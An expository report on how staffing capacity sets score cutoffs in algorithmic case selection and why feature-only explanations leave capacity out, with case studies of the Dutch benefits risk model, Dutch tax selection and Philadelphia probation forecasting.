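# Score cutoffs that move with capacity, and AI explanations that leave them out

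## How capacity sets a cutoff, and what a reason about one case leaves out

Tax authorities, benefit agencies, hospitals and immigration ministries often have more cases than their staff can examine. A case can be a person, an application, a tax return or a file. Many of these organizations use a statistical model to score each case, then work down from the highest score as far as they can. The score usually estimates a probability, such as the chance that a benefit claim contains an error. The cases ranked together in one period form the pool. Capacity, written k, is the number of cases the staff can handle in that period, given their budget and backlog. If the office takes the k cases with the highest scores, the lowest score among them is the cutoff.

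The cutoff in such an office is capacity-driven, which means it depends on how many of the ranked cases the office can handle, and nobody has to choose a minimum score. It moves when two caseworkers go on leave or a new budget pays for more audits. A case-level reason explains why a particular case was selected. A feature-only reason is a case-level reason that cites the case's own characteristics, such as "high risk" or "irregular income", and leaves out the cutoff, the capacity and the pool. The office may give a feature-only reason to the person whose case is selected. The dispute is over whether that reason misleads when the cutoff moves with capacity and, if it does, what the office should say instead.

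### The selection rule

An office ranks n cases by score, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₙ, and has k places. It selects the k highest-ranked cases, so the cutoff is the k-th highest score, sₖ. Ties need an extra rule, such as date of arrival. A case's score affects the outcome only through its rank, which also depends on the other scores in the pool. The outcome for a case can therefore change even when nothing about the case has changed.

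A hypothetical office receives 1,000 cases a week. Case A scores 0.62, and 45 cases score higher, so A ranks 46th. Case B ranks 5th.

| Week | Cases in pool | Places (k) | Cutoff | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full staff | 1,000 | 60 | 0.59 | 46th, in | 5th, in |
| Short of staff | 1,000 | 40 | 0.64 | 46th, out | 5th, in |
| Full staff, heavy intake | 1,500 | 60 | 0.64 | about 69th, out | 7th or 8th, in |

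The short-staffed week and the week of heavy intake have the same cutoff because each has places for 4 per cent of its cases (40 of 1,000 and 60 of 1,500), and the larger pool has the same mix of cases as the smaller one.

Suppose capacity takes each whole value from 40 to 60 once over 21 weeks, with 1,000 cases each week and A's file unchanged. The office selects A in the 15 weeks with at least 46 places, but not in the other six. It selects B in all 21. A is a marginal case, meaning that the office selects it at some ordinary levels of capacity but not at others. In this office, the cases ranked 41st to 60th are all marginal, so they make up 20 of the 60 cases selected in a fully staffed week.

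The asymmetry between A and B is general. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, analyse schemes that serve ranked categories of people in order until the budget runs out. Everyone above the cutoff category, the one in which the budget runs out, gets a place. Everyone below it gets none, and those in it share the remaining places. Suppose there are 60 places, with 50 cases in the higher categories and 40 in the cutoff category. Ten places remain for the 40 cases, so each has a 25 per cent chance. One more arrival in a higher category cuts that chance to 22.5 per cent, while arrivals in lower categories don't affect anyone above them. Ranking cases one by one, as the invented office does, is the special case in which each category holds one person. Moon and Guha write about scarce benefits, which people want, but the arithmetic is the same for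 an audit.

### Why the cutoff might rightly move

The moving cutoff looks arbitrary from A's side, but a fixed one also causes problems. If the cutoff is fixed at 0.59, 60 cases are above it in a week with 40 places, so something other than the score, perhaps the order of arrival, has to decide which 20 to drop. If it is fixed at 0.64, only 40 cases are above it in a week with 60 places, and a third of the staff's time goes unused.

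Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) model this intuition in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* and find it only partly right. In their model, a service has room for M of N people. An algorithm ranks everyone and flags those above a cutoff. Flagged people are more likely to request the service than unflagged people, and if requests exceed M, the service assigns places at random among those who asked. The aim is to maximise the total value of the cases served, such as the number of treated patients who were ill.

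The worked example has 100 people whose true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An unflagged person makes a request with probability 0.1, and a flagged person with probability 0.6. With room for 40, the best policy flags the top 60, which yields 60 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.1 = 40 requests and fills every place. Flagging only the top 40 would yield 30 requests and leave ten places empty. With room for 20, flagging the top 20 fills every place, with 12 requests from flagged people and 8 from the rest, but flagging 30 gives a better result. Requests rise to 25, so five people go without, but flagged people take a larger share of the places and the average value of a served request rises from 0.70 to 0.71. With 40 flagged, the average falls back to 0.70 because the flagged group includes more people with lower scores.

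In general, too, the best cutoff is the lower of two candidates. The first brings in just enough requests to fill capacity, and the second gets the most value out of each place. While capacity is ample, the first is lower, so the best cutoff moves with every change in M. Once capacity is scarce enough, the second is lower, and the best cutoff stops moving. So scarcity alone does not justify filling exactly the available places from the top.

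The complication comes entirely from people who ask unprompted. Chan and colleagues show that when no one does, the best policy is to fill capacity with the highest-scoring cases. If every flag also leads to service, their formula reduces to the k-th highest score. Audits and benefit checks should come close to this, since few people volunteer for them, though tip-offs that trigger a check would bring the complication back.

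To measure how much the choice of cutoff matters, they simulated alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using the records of 85,160 patient encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. A physician assistant there covers about 200 patients in a shift and can check on only some of them. The simulation drew 200 patients at a time, 8,000 times, varied the number of possible checks from 10 to 100, and counted the sepsis cases that the checks caught. Cutoffs fixed at the top 20 or the top 40 per cent of scores caught up to 40 per cent fewer sepsis cases than the best cutoff. A hospital would need roughly 67 per cent more checking capacity to make up a 40 per cent loss. For the commercial score that the hospitals were considering, the parameters imply a best cutoff that flags 8 per cent of patients until about 28 checks a shift are possible. Beyond that, the cutoff loosens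 as capacity grows, and at 50 checks it flags 30 per cent.

The 40 per cent figure comes from a simulation on past records. The probabilities of a check, 0.1 without an alert and 0.6 with one, came from consulting a clinician at the hospitals. Still, a fixed cutoff suits at most a narrow range of staffing levels, and the direction of that result does not depend on the exact figures.

Capacity can also shift from hour to hour. In *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems*, Hu, Li and Wager (2025) study admission to a queue and find that the best cutoff depends on how long the queue is. Their rule may turn away a patient whom treatment would help, because someone likely to arrive later would benefit more from the place.

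An office may also have a view about how high a score should be before it acts at all. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, combine such a view with a hard limit on numbers. They compute a preferred threshold, which balances missed cases, false alarms and gaps between demographic groups, and a capacity threshold, the lowest cutoff that keeps selections within the limit. The deployed cutoff is the stricter of the two:

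cutoff = max(capacity threshold, preferred threshold).

Chan and colleagues arrive at the same form when the number of flags is rationed. Singh and colleagues tried 9,000 configurations on three public datasets, covering income, reoffending and diabetes. With a limit of 25 per cent of the pool, capacity set the cutoff in 80.8 per cent of configurations, compared with 98.7 per cent at a limit of 10 per cent and 42.1 per cent at a limit of 40 per cent. These percentages depend heavily on the weights, so they are not estimates of how often staffing sets the cutoff in real offices. When Singh and colleagues put little weight on missed cases, the preferred threshold was often the stricter one, and capacity set the cutoff only 32.2 per cent of the time.

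The switch between the two thresholds matters more for explanation than the percentages do. Above a critical capacity, the cutoff stays at the preferred threshold, some places remain empty, and a case's score alone determines the decision, so a reason that cites only the case's features is a fair account of it. Below the critical capacity, the score is not enough to determine the decision without k.

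### Three questions about case A

Any event has more causes than anyone could list, so an explanation has to select some of them. According to an influential account of how people select, "Why P?" means "Why P rather than Q?", where Q, called the foil, is what the questioner expected to happen instead. An answer that cites a difference between P and Q is a contrastive explanation. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of philosophy and psychology for AI researchers, ranks this among the most important findings for anyone who builds systems that explain themselves.

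The philosopher Peter Lipton gave the standard rule, called the difference condition. An explanation of why P happened (the fact) rather than Q (the foil) should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Suppose a program labels a picture "crow" and a user asks why it did not choose "magpie". The magpie's white colouring helps answer the question, but the beak and wings don't, because both birds have them. Lipton added that fact and foil need largely similar histories, or there are too many differences for any to stand out. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026), which restates the condition in a formal logic, warns that citing differences may not be enough. Two tax returns have different file numbers, but that difference explains nothing unless the file number affected the score.

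Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, uses Van Bouwel and Weber's division of foils into three kinds: contrasts between objects, contrasts over time, and contrasts between two properties that one object might have had. Each kind applies naturally to case A in the week with 60 places.

The question "Why A rather than another case this week?" compares A with a case that wasn't picked, such as the one ranked 300th. Both cases were in the same pool, with the same staff and the same cutoff, so those facts can't explain why only A was picked. A was picked because its features gave it a higher score, and a feature-only reason gives exactly that explanation. The exception is a tie at the cutoff. If two cases have the same score and a lottery picks one, no feature explains the choice.

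Someone might ask, "Why A this week and not last?" Last week the office had 40 places. A's features were the same in both weeks, so they can't explain the difference. Miller's account covers cases where the same input gets a different output because the system has changed. His example is a model retrained on new data. A new staffing level has the same effect but leaves the scoring model unchanged. Answering with A's features repeats the mistake in Miller's story of Elizabeth and the door. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since heat is a reason for both.

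In the question "What would have spared A?", the foil is simply that the office had not selected A. Lipton observed that asking "Why P rather than not-P?" amounts to asking for all the causes of P, because no particular alternative narrows them down. For A, the answer involves both features and capacity. A's features would have had to differ enough to lower the score from 0.62 to below that of the case now ranked 61st, which would take the 60th place once A dropped below it. Or the office could have had 45 places instead of 60, or 15 more cases could have come in with scores above A's. Even the answer about features needs the cutoff, because without it A cannot know how large a change would have been enough. Recourse, meaning advice on what a person could change to get a different decision, also depends on the cutoff, so it can fail if the cutoff moves after the advice goes out.

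Someone who asks only "Why me?" could mean any of these questions. According to the work Miller surveys, people tend to ask for explanations when something surprises them, and the foil is what they had expected instead. If a person's file drew no attention last year and hasn't changed since, the surprise is that the outcome changed. A list of features answers a different question, but it may look like a complete answer to the one the person meant.

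### Three charges against a feature-only reason

Suppose A's letter reads: "We selected your claim because of irregular income and three recent changes of address." A critic can object that the letter is false, that it omits something the outcome depended on, or that it suggests a fixed standard.

The hardest objection to defend is that the letter is false. The features did raise the score, and without them A would not have been among the top 60. They also meet the definition of an actual cause that Miller takes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, a factor is an actual cause of an event if both occurred, changing the factor would have prevented the event with certain other things held fixed, and no part of the factor would meet these conditions by itself. The letter would be false only if it claimed more, for example that A's score had passed a level at which the office always acts.

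The charge of omission is stronger, because the 60 places meet the same definition of an actual cause. The office would have passed A over if there had been only 40. But by this definition capacity is also a cause of B's selection, since B would have missed out if there had been only four places. Every explanation omits some actual causes, so the critic needs a principle for deciding which omissions count.

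Defenders of the letter can argue that capacity is a background condition and not a cause. John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), denied that this distinction had any deep basis. He held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that people single out one of them for convenience. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), replied that ordinary and legal practice singles out causes on principle, by looking for what is abnormal or deliberate against a normal background. The philosopher Germund Hesslow gives the example of a barn fire. The hay was dry, there was oxygen in the air, there were no sprinklers, and somebody dropped a lit cigarette. All of these were necessary, but people name the cigarette as the cause, because barns that don't burn have oxygen too. The defenders can say that capacity is like the oxygen, since every office has a finite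 staff and every ranking has to stop somewhere, and that A's irregular income is like the cigarette.

Miller describes Hesslow's test for this, which compares an object that has some property with a reference class of other objects. A factor explains the property if, first, the other objects would have had the property had the factor been true of them, and second, the object would not have had the property without the factor. Oxygen fails the first condition because other barns have oxygen and have not burned.

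In the invented cases, the factor to test is this week's 60 places, and the comparison is last week, which had 40. For B, the 60 places don't meet the second part of the test, because B gets in with 40 as well, so the defender is right about B. For A, they meet both parts, because A would have got in last week with 60 places and would have been left out this week with 40. A's features don't meet the first part, since A had them last week and the office passed it over. In this comparison, A's features are a background condition, like the oxygen, and the extra places made the difference, like the cigarette.

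A defender could object that the comparison with last week begs the question, and it is certainly a choice. Rebecca Schweder, writing on why everyday explanations name one factor among several, argues that the beliefs and presuppositions of the two parties fix the reference class, which determines the factor named. If A's owner is comparing A with other people's claims, the explanation should name A's features. But an office that writes only about features has chosen that reference class without asking the owner.

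The defender can also argue that an explanation need only mention abnormal conditions. Anything between 40 and 60 places is ordinary in this office, so perhaps no particular level deserves mention. This helps a little with A, because the office selects A in 15 weeks of 21, and capacity matters most to the explanation in the six weeks when it does not. The argument does not help with a case ranked 58th, which is selected only in the three weeks of 21 with 58, 59 or 60 places. For that case, a nearly full staff is the unusual circumstance. Hart and Honoré themselves allowed that oxygen could be the cause of a fire in a factory that takes special precautions to keep it out. The background-condition reply therefore holds for B, is arguable for A, and fails for the 58th case, even though all three letters could be worded the same way.

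The last charge, that a reason citing only features suggests a fixed standard, does not depend on calling capacity a cause. "High risk" sounds like "high temperature", a reading above a fixed line. There is some psychological reason to expect people to hear it that way. Miller's survey reports an argument by Cimpian and Salomon that people asked to explain something turn to its inherent features before outside circumstances, because the circumstances come to mind less readily even when people know of them. A reader with that habit will not think of staffing unless prompted. This evidence is about explanation in general, not official letters, but "high risk" was open to that reading at Philadelphia's probation department, which sized its high-risk group to its staff.

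B's letter also gives the impression of a fixed standard, but a forecast based on it would be right, since B will come up again next week at any ordinary level of staffing. If A's owner concludes from the letter that an unchanged file will always come up, they would be wrong in 6 of 21 weeks. The owner of the case ranked 58th would be wrong in 18.

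## Dutch benefit checks, 2013 to 2019: the number selected followed the staff available

The Dutch government pays many households a monthly benefit towards rent or childcare. Payments are provisional until the benefits office settles the final amount after the end of the year, and anyone who has received too much has to repay the excess. From April 2013 the office, Toeslagen, then part of the tax authority, used what it called the risk classification model to choose which new applications and changes to existing ones to check manually before paying out.

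The model became widely known through the childcare benefits scandal. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) recounts how the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amnesty treats the model as a small part of the scandal, whose other causes included harsh rules and rigid readings of the law.

After Amnesty's report, parliament asked the government to make the model public. Alexandra van Huffelen, the State Secretary responsible, replied that nobody could turn software into readable documents at the press of a button, and instead explained how the model worked in two letters. Both are from the Ministerie van Financiën (2021) and titled *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* ("Letter from the State Secretary for Finance"). The first is dated 26 November 2021, and the second followed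 on 8 December.

### From a draft decision to a manual check

Once a month, before the payments went out, the office's computer system drew up draft decisions with the total benefit for the year. The office added information such as the number of people registered at the applicant's address, then ran the rent and childcare drafts through the model separately. The model gave each application a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The office picked the applications with the highest scores, and an automated filter then removed some so that a check would not interfere with other work, such as an objection already in progress. Reviewers checked the remaining applications against the legal requirements.

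New applicants received nothing until a reviewer had checked their application, which sometimes took several months. Van Huffelen acknowledged that this could put them in financial difficulty. People who had asked for an increase in an existing benefit kept receiving the old amount until the review was done.

For childcare benefit, the score used features including the type of care, the distance between home and the care provider, income, existing benefit debts, and the age and number of the children. Staff trained the model to link features with errors, using thousands of applications that reviewers had found correct or incorrect. For example, reviewers had found errors more often where parents paid only a small contribution, so a small contribution could add a lot to the score. Staff kept adding new examples, many of them applications the model had selected. This changed the weights, so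 the effect of a feature could differ from one month to the next.

Some applications with high scores never reached a reviewer. According to Van Huffelen's December letter, the office did not select applications in which nothing had changed, those it had checked recently, or those with an objection pending. In the invented office, case A's unchanged file came up every week, but a Dutch application normally had one chance of selection, in the month when it was new or changed, and no other until it changed again. An applicant would therefore not have seen the same file passed over in March and selected in April. The relevant comparison is with somebody else's identical application, or with the same request made a month earlier.

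### How the office decided how many to check

Van Huffelen's first letter describes what this report calls a capacity-driven cutoff. The office decided how many applications to check based on its capacity to handle them, and when it had little, it sent reviewers only the applications with the highest risk.

She also said the rule was meant to keep the delay in payment as short as possible. A fixed cutoff would have selected just as many people in a month with few reviewers, and they would have waited longer for their money. Tying the number selected to the staff available spared them that extra wait, but it also meant that whether some applications were selected depended on how many reviewers were available.

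In the December letter, Van Huffelen added that a score depended on the scores of the rest of the population, so an individual score gave little indication of the chance of selection. Her wording could mean that the model calculated each score relative to the others, or only that a score's significance depended on them. The second reading fits better with her account of how the model calculated scores from an application's features. Either way, an applicant who learned that her score was 0.6 would still not have known whether to expect a check.

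The published distribution suggests that she might have learned little from the words "high risk". The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2. An application at 0.3 therefore had six times the average score and scored higher than at least nine in ten others, but it might still have been far below the cutoff.

The office picked few applications to check. A later study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), puts the total at almost 93,000, about 67,000 for rent and 26,000 for childcare. That averages about 1,160 a month from April 2013 to November 2019, including some 330 for childcare. (If the count starts in January 2014, as an earlier letter to parliament suggests, the average is about 1,310.) The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, reported in 2020 that about 583,000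 households received childcare benefit. If only one in ten of these households had a new or changed application in a given month, the office would have checked about one in 180 of those applications. An application could then have outscored 99 per cent of the others and still been paid without a check.

The one-in-ten share is an assumption, and the averages hide how the cutoff changed from month to month. Counting the marginal cases would require the number of places and the lowest selected score for each month. The letters to parliament show that capacity set the cutoff, but they include neither figure, so they don't show how far the cutoff moved.

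The same office also ran a check with a fixed cutoff, called "high benefit, high risk", which selected childcare applications above a set yearly amount. The office could have given a parent selected this way a complete reason in one sentence, by saying that her benefit was above that amount. It could not explain the model's selections this way, because there was no score at which the office always acted.

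### The end of the checks in 2019

In late 2019 the number of places fell to zero. Objections and complaints were piling up, so the office moved its available reviewers to them and stopped using the model to select applications. The government's accounts of the date differ by at most one monthly round. Van Huffelen wrote in the November letter that the office no longer used the model from November 2019. Her successor, Aukje de Vries, wrote in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) that the office used it through the end of that month, and the 2024 study agrees with De Vries.

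The stop is a natural test of what selection depended on. An application that reviewers would have checked in September went to payment without this check in December, even if its features and score would have been the same. The office did not withdraw the model until July 2020, when its managers concluded that it did not comply with privacy law. Until the middle of that month, the scores also helped to choose addresses for joint investigations with other public bodies, as De Vries reported in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023). But a high score no longer led to a benefit check, because nobody was free to do one.

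Capacity may not have been the only reason the checks stopped, since growing unease may have made them easier to give up. In November 2019 an advisory committee had asked for an analysis of the 1,000 highest childcare scores, which showed how heavily they fell on vulnerable groups. The office had also applied the law strictly until the end of October. Still, the reason on record is the backlog, and managers chose to move every reviewer to other work. Because that move was both abnormal and deliberate, it weakens the defence that capacity is only a background condition.

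The fall to zero also does not show what share of applications moved in and out of selection as staffing varied between ordinary months. Any office with no places for checks would select no applications, not even the one with the highest score.

### What a check led to

According to the 2024 study, reviewers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the selected applications. De Vries reported in 2023 that they raised it in almost 6,000 cases. The 93,000 applications came from just over 80,000 people. The government has since recognised about 5,500 of them as victims of the wider scandal. Applicants filed 3,700 objections and 334 appeals.

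The reduction rate of 60 to 70 per cent reflects how the office handled the selected applications as well as how good the model was at finding errors. Until late 2019, a reviewer who found that some information was missing, or that a parent had not paid a small part of her own contribution, could stop the whole benefit and reclaim it. The annex to the 2024 study includes a sample of 100 childcare applications that the model selected and reviewers then stopped. The office had requested evidence in 92 of them. Two applicants replied in full and 88 replied incompletely or not at all. The office sent a reminder to only six of those 88, although the law required one before it could stop a benefit. Many of these benefits may have ended because the paperwork was incomplete, whether or not the family was entitled to the money.

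The study mainly aimed to find out whether reviewers treated applications selected by the model more harshly than those selected by other checks. Staff who had not handled the model's cases went through 2,400 files, half of them selected by the model, and recorded each step. Two professors validated the design and the results. For childcare, the comparison group came from the check on high benefits.

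| Childcare files in the sample | Selected by the model | Selected for a high benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Files examined | 600 | 600 |
| Office requested evidence | 448 | 499 |
| No reply, or an incomplete one | 221 | 197 |
| Office then sent a reminder | 71 | 14 |
| Office phoned the applicant or a third party | 96 | 77 |
| Reviewer marked the applicant for manual handling of later changes | 233 | 186 |
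| Office added the applicant to its fraud-signal register within a year | 17 | 24 |

The two columns are similar, and where they differ, the model's group often did better. The study found no sign that the office treated that group more harshly. But the researchers drew equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits for both groups, so the sample cannot show whether selection by the model made a stop or a reduction more likely. The comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable, since the office had recently checked those people and asked for evidence in just 12 of 600 files. The researchers did not reassess whether the original decisions were right or examine harm to people's private lives.

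The study also compares one kind of check with another, but the alternative for a marginal application was no check that month. If the office had had two fewer reviewers, the applicant would have received the benefit or the increase on time and kept it at least until the office settled the year's final amount. An error could then have led to a larger repayment, which was why the office checked early. The study does not measure the difference between being checked and not being checked, although capacity determined which of the two happened to these applications.

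One row of the table suggests that the difference could last. A reviewer could mark an applicant for "deviating treatment", which sent every new application or change to manual handling regardless of its score. Reviewers did this in 233 of the 600 childcare files from the model. The follow-up was usually light, with new requests for evidence in only seven of those 233 files. But someone selected because the office was fully staffed one month could still face manual handling in months when it was not.

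### What applicants could find out

As far as the record shows, the people selected received no reason for their selection, not even a feature-only one, and the reviewers could not have supplied one. Van Huffelen wrote that reviewers knew neither the score nor why they had been given the application. Amnesty International also found that officials had no access to the information behind a score. It added that parents who asked what was wrong with their application, or which evidence was missing, were often "met with silence".

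The 2024 study gives a more favourable picture of the letters. The staff who reviewed the files judged that the office had clearly stated what it needed in 441 of the 448 childcare cases and 418 of the 423 rent cases where it requested evidence. Amnesty was describing the treatment of parents in the scandal as a whole, so both accounts may be right. A letter can list the documents to send without explaining what the office doubts or why it chose this application, and a parent who wrote back to ask might well have got no answer.

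If the office had wanted to answer, it would have struggled to explain even the part that features played. In the December letter, Van Huffelen said it was impossible to say how much any single indicator had added to the score over time, because the indicators strengthened and weakened one another. If staff removed one, the others shifted. The office could still have named the features that made an application stand out, but any claim about their exact contribution would have been doubtful.

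De Vries's 2022 letter partly explains what would have spared an applicant from being checked. Her ministry compared the roughly 79,000 people whom reviewers checked between 2014 and 2019 with everyone receiving the benefits at the time, and found clear differences in the averages on many indicators. She concluded that a selected person who had differed on one feature would probably still have been in the highest risk group. If she is right, a letter citing distance from the childcare provider would have given a reason that usually made no difference to the outcome, while a smaller staff could have changed it.

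That conclusion rests on group averages, so it needs some care. It is plausible for applications that scored far above the cutoff. An application just above the cutoff could have fallen below it if a single feature had been different, or if the office had been able to do a few fewer checks. Being in the highest risk group also did not guarantee selection, because the office checked only as many applications from that group as it could handle.

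In September 2021, the office piloted a different approach on 500 applications for rent benefit. In the new model, staff set the indicators from experience and gave them no weights. One indicator was a rent that changed three times in quick succession, which might mean that the applicant didn't know which figure to enter. An application that met at least one indicator could go to a reviewer, who knew the reason and told the applicant. This feature-only reason is useful because the applicant learns what to check, but it is complete only if reviewers can handle every application that meets an indicator.

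### Nationality

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and applicants without it received a higher score. The office removed this indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using it had been unlawful and discriminatory. According to the Dutch trade publication Computable, the authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the processing of applicants' nationality. Amnesty International called the practice racial profiling. In its 2022 analysis, the ministry identified a second indicator linked to nationality, the age of a person's citizen service number, which the designers had included to estimate how long the person had been in the country. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those checked.

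This wrong lies in the score, so disclosing the cutoff would not have fixed it. The office could, for example, have accurately told a parent that there were 330 places that month and that her application ranked 200th, even though the ranking itself was unlawful. That explanation might even have done harm by presenting the size of the staff as a neutral reason for a result that her nationality had helped to produce. The cutoff still depended on the number of reviewers after the office removed nationality from the model.

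Both problems can affect the same application. De Vries wrote that the lack of Dutch nationality could never by itself lead to selection, but it could have tipped the result for someone whose other features left her just short of the cutoff, and that cutoff depended on the staff available. Nobody can now say how often this happened, because the ministry has concluded that it cannot reconstruct the selections.

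### Tax returns in 2024

The tax authority was still adjusting its selection to the staff available after the benefits model was no longer in use, according to Pels Rijcken's *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (March 2024). Pels Rijcken is the law firm that serves as State Advocate, the government's legal adviser. The finance ministry had asked it how European data protection law applies to automated selection.

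The tax authority and the benefits office both start by using rules to select cases automatically. One rule for tax returns selects those with deductions that are high relative to income. Another selects people deducting mortgage interest for the first time, because they often make mistakes. The rules tend to select more returns and applications than the staff can check manually. When this happens, the tax authority automatically narrows down the returns further, using criteria that take account of the backlog and the available capacity, among other things. The advice does not list those criteria, so it is unclear whether the authority ranks the returns by score, as the benefits office did, or narrows them down another way.

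Someone who asks why the authority is checking her return might be told that she has deducted mortgage interest for the first time. That explains why a rule picked out her return, but the further selection may have dropped other returns that the same rule picked out. Only this later step, where capacity comes in, can explain why hers was kept.

Pels Rijcken also considered how much a check matters to the person concerned. A check can require her to supply more information, delay the decision, reveal other irregularities and make checks in later years more likely. The firm argued that even the selective use of a lawful power can have a considerable effect, because a manual check is more likely than an automated one to produce an unfavourable result for her. This was its reply to the objection that the authority may check anybody, so a person it selects has lost nothing she was entitled to.

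## Probation in Philadelphia: a high-risk group sized to the staff

Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department decided how many cases it could handle only when it built a new model, rather than every month as the Dutch benefits office did. That decision became part of its definition of "high risk". The department supervises people serving sentences in the community, most of them on probation. Before 2009, a typical probationer saw an officer once a month for 10 to 15 minutes, regardless of his record. The department's leaders wanted officers to spend more of their time on people likely to commit violent crimes, and did not expect to get more officers.

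They turned to the University of Pennsylvania, where Geoffrey Barnes, Jordan Hyatt and the criminologist and statistician Richard Berk built a forecasting tool. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes three successive models, which went into use in 2009, 2010 and 2011.

### What the tool forecast

Each time someone began a term of probation, the tool forecast their behaviour over the next two years. "High Risk" meant at least one serious offence, defined as murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime. "Moderate Risk" meant only less serious offences, and "Low Risk" meant none. An offence counted if it led to charges in Philadelphia, even without a conviction.

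The tool used a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. The 2011 model had 500 trees and used 12 facts about each person, including age, home zip code, earlier stays in the county jail and the time since the last serious offence. One tree first checks whether the person faced a charge for violence as an adult before turning 26, and the result determines what it checks next. Each tree ends in a vote for one category, and the tool adds up the votes.

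The forecast determined which division supervised the person. *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (Ritter, 2013) reports that officers with high-risk probationers had the smallest caseloads. These probationers reported once a week. *Intensive community supervision for high risk offenders does little to reduce crime* (Hyatt and Barnes, 2015) describes an earlier trial in which less serious offenders reported twice a year to officers with almost 400 cases each. Offending did not rise appreciably.

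### How staffing set the boundary

The department's leaders spent weeks examining caseloads and staffing and concluded that they could supervise at most about 15 per cent of the caseload as High Risk, with 25 to 30 per cent as Moderate and the remaining 55 to 60 per cent as Low. Barnes said in an interview for the National Institute of Justice, the federal research agency that funded the work, that the team could never have built the model without knowing that the high-risk group "couldn't go much above 15 or 18 percent".

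That limit affected what could count as a serious offence. The leaders preferred to supervise some people too closely rather than miss someone dangerous, so the model had to forecast serious offences for more people than would commit them. The share of cases that led to a serious offence therefore had to be well below 15 per cent. Adding burglary and simple assault to the list of serious offences would have raised that share, and forecasting over five years instead of two would have taken it past 15 per cent even without those two offences. Under the definition the leaders chose, 9.7 per cent of the cases used to build the 2011 model led to a serious offence.

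The limit also changed how errors were weighted in the model. A false negative is a person who commits a serious offence after a lower forecast, and a false positive is a person forecast as High Risk who commits no serious offence. Before building the model, the researchers asked the leaders how many false positives were as bad as one false negative, and the leaders said ten. A model built on that ratio put far more people in the High Risk category than the department could manage. Barnes recalls that at one of the meetings Ritter describes, the practitioners objected that they couldn't have 35 per cent of their caseload on high-risk supervision. After several more attempts, the ratio came down to about 2.6 to one.

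A textbook calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that someone will commit a serious offence, and suppose that missing such a person is c times as bad as supervising someone closely for nothing. Close supervision is then worthwhile when

p × c > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + c).

With c = 10 the boundary is about 9 per cent, close to the average for the whole caseload. With c = 2.6 it is about 28 per cent. These figures are only a guide, because the forest counts votes and does not apply this formula. The 2.6 is also just the ratio of false positives to false negatives (11,700 to 4,468), which need not match how bad the leaders thought each error was. But the lower c clearly raises the boundary. The leaders' first answer was a judgement about harm, and they gave it up because they lacked the officers to act on it. This fits well with Singh and colleagues' rule that the stricter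 of a preferred threshold and a capacity threshold applies.

### How often the forecasts came true

Of the 18,812 cases that the 2011 model forecast as High Risk in the data used to build it, 37.8 per cent were followed by a serious offence within two years. Each tree in the model was tested on cases held back from its training, but more than a third of the people in the data had several cases. A tree could therefore have been trained on one of a person's cases and tested on another, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was.

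Barnes and Hyatt also tried the models on 15,088 cases from 2001 that had not been used to build any of them. Of the 2,253 cases that the 2011 model forecast as High Risk, 20.9 per cent led to a serious offence and 45 per cent led to no new charge. These cases were older and the people in them offended somewhat less, so the serious-offence rate among current probationers forecast as High Risk may have been higher.

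The forecasts still distinguished between levels of risk. Among the 2001 cases not forecast as High Risk, 6.8 per cent led to a serious offence, about a third of the rate in the High Risk group. After eight years, nearly 45 per cent of the High Risk cases had led to one, compared with 27 per cent of the Moderate and 14 per cent of the Low. Barnes and Hyatt conclude that many of the false positives correctly predicted offences, which came later than forecast.

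They also write that High Risk cases were more than 13 times as likely as the others to lead to a serious offence, and Ritter repeats this figure, but it is a ratio of odds. In the construction data, 37.8 per cent of High Risk cases led to a serious offence, compared with 4.4 per cent of the others, which makes them about 8.6 times as likely to do so. In the 2001 cases, the factor is about 3.

Overall accuracy is even less informative. The 2011 model put 66.1 per cent of the construction cases and 57.8 per cent of the 2001 cases in the right category. Calling everybody Low Risk would have been right for 59.4 per cent of the construction cases and 63.2 per cent of the 2001 cases. Barnes and Hyatt point out the 59.4 per cent figure themselves, and reply that such a forecast would have made only the errors the department most wanted to avoid.

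### A boundary that moved with each new model

The files from 2001 stayed the same while the models changed, so they give some idea of how far the boundary moved.

| Results on the same 2001 cases | 2009 model | 2010 model | 2011 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast as High Risk | 12.0% | 13.5% | 14.9% |
| High Risk forecasts followed by a serious offence | 22.3% | 21.5% | 20.9% |
| Serious offenders whom the model had forecast as High Risk | 29.9% | 32.4% | 35.0% |
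| False positives for each false negative | 1.49 | 1.75 | 2.03 |

The High Risk group grew by about 440 cases between the first model and the last, so at least that many cases, roughly a fifth of the final group, would have had a lower forecast in 2009. Individual cases may have moved because the models used different predictors, but Barnes and Hyatt attribute the group's growth to the department's increasing comfort with a larger high-risk caseload. The larger group included about 70 more cases that led to a serious offence. That is some 15 per cent of the net increase, so at the margin a "high risk" forecast meant a chance of serious offence closer to one in seven than one in five.

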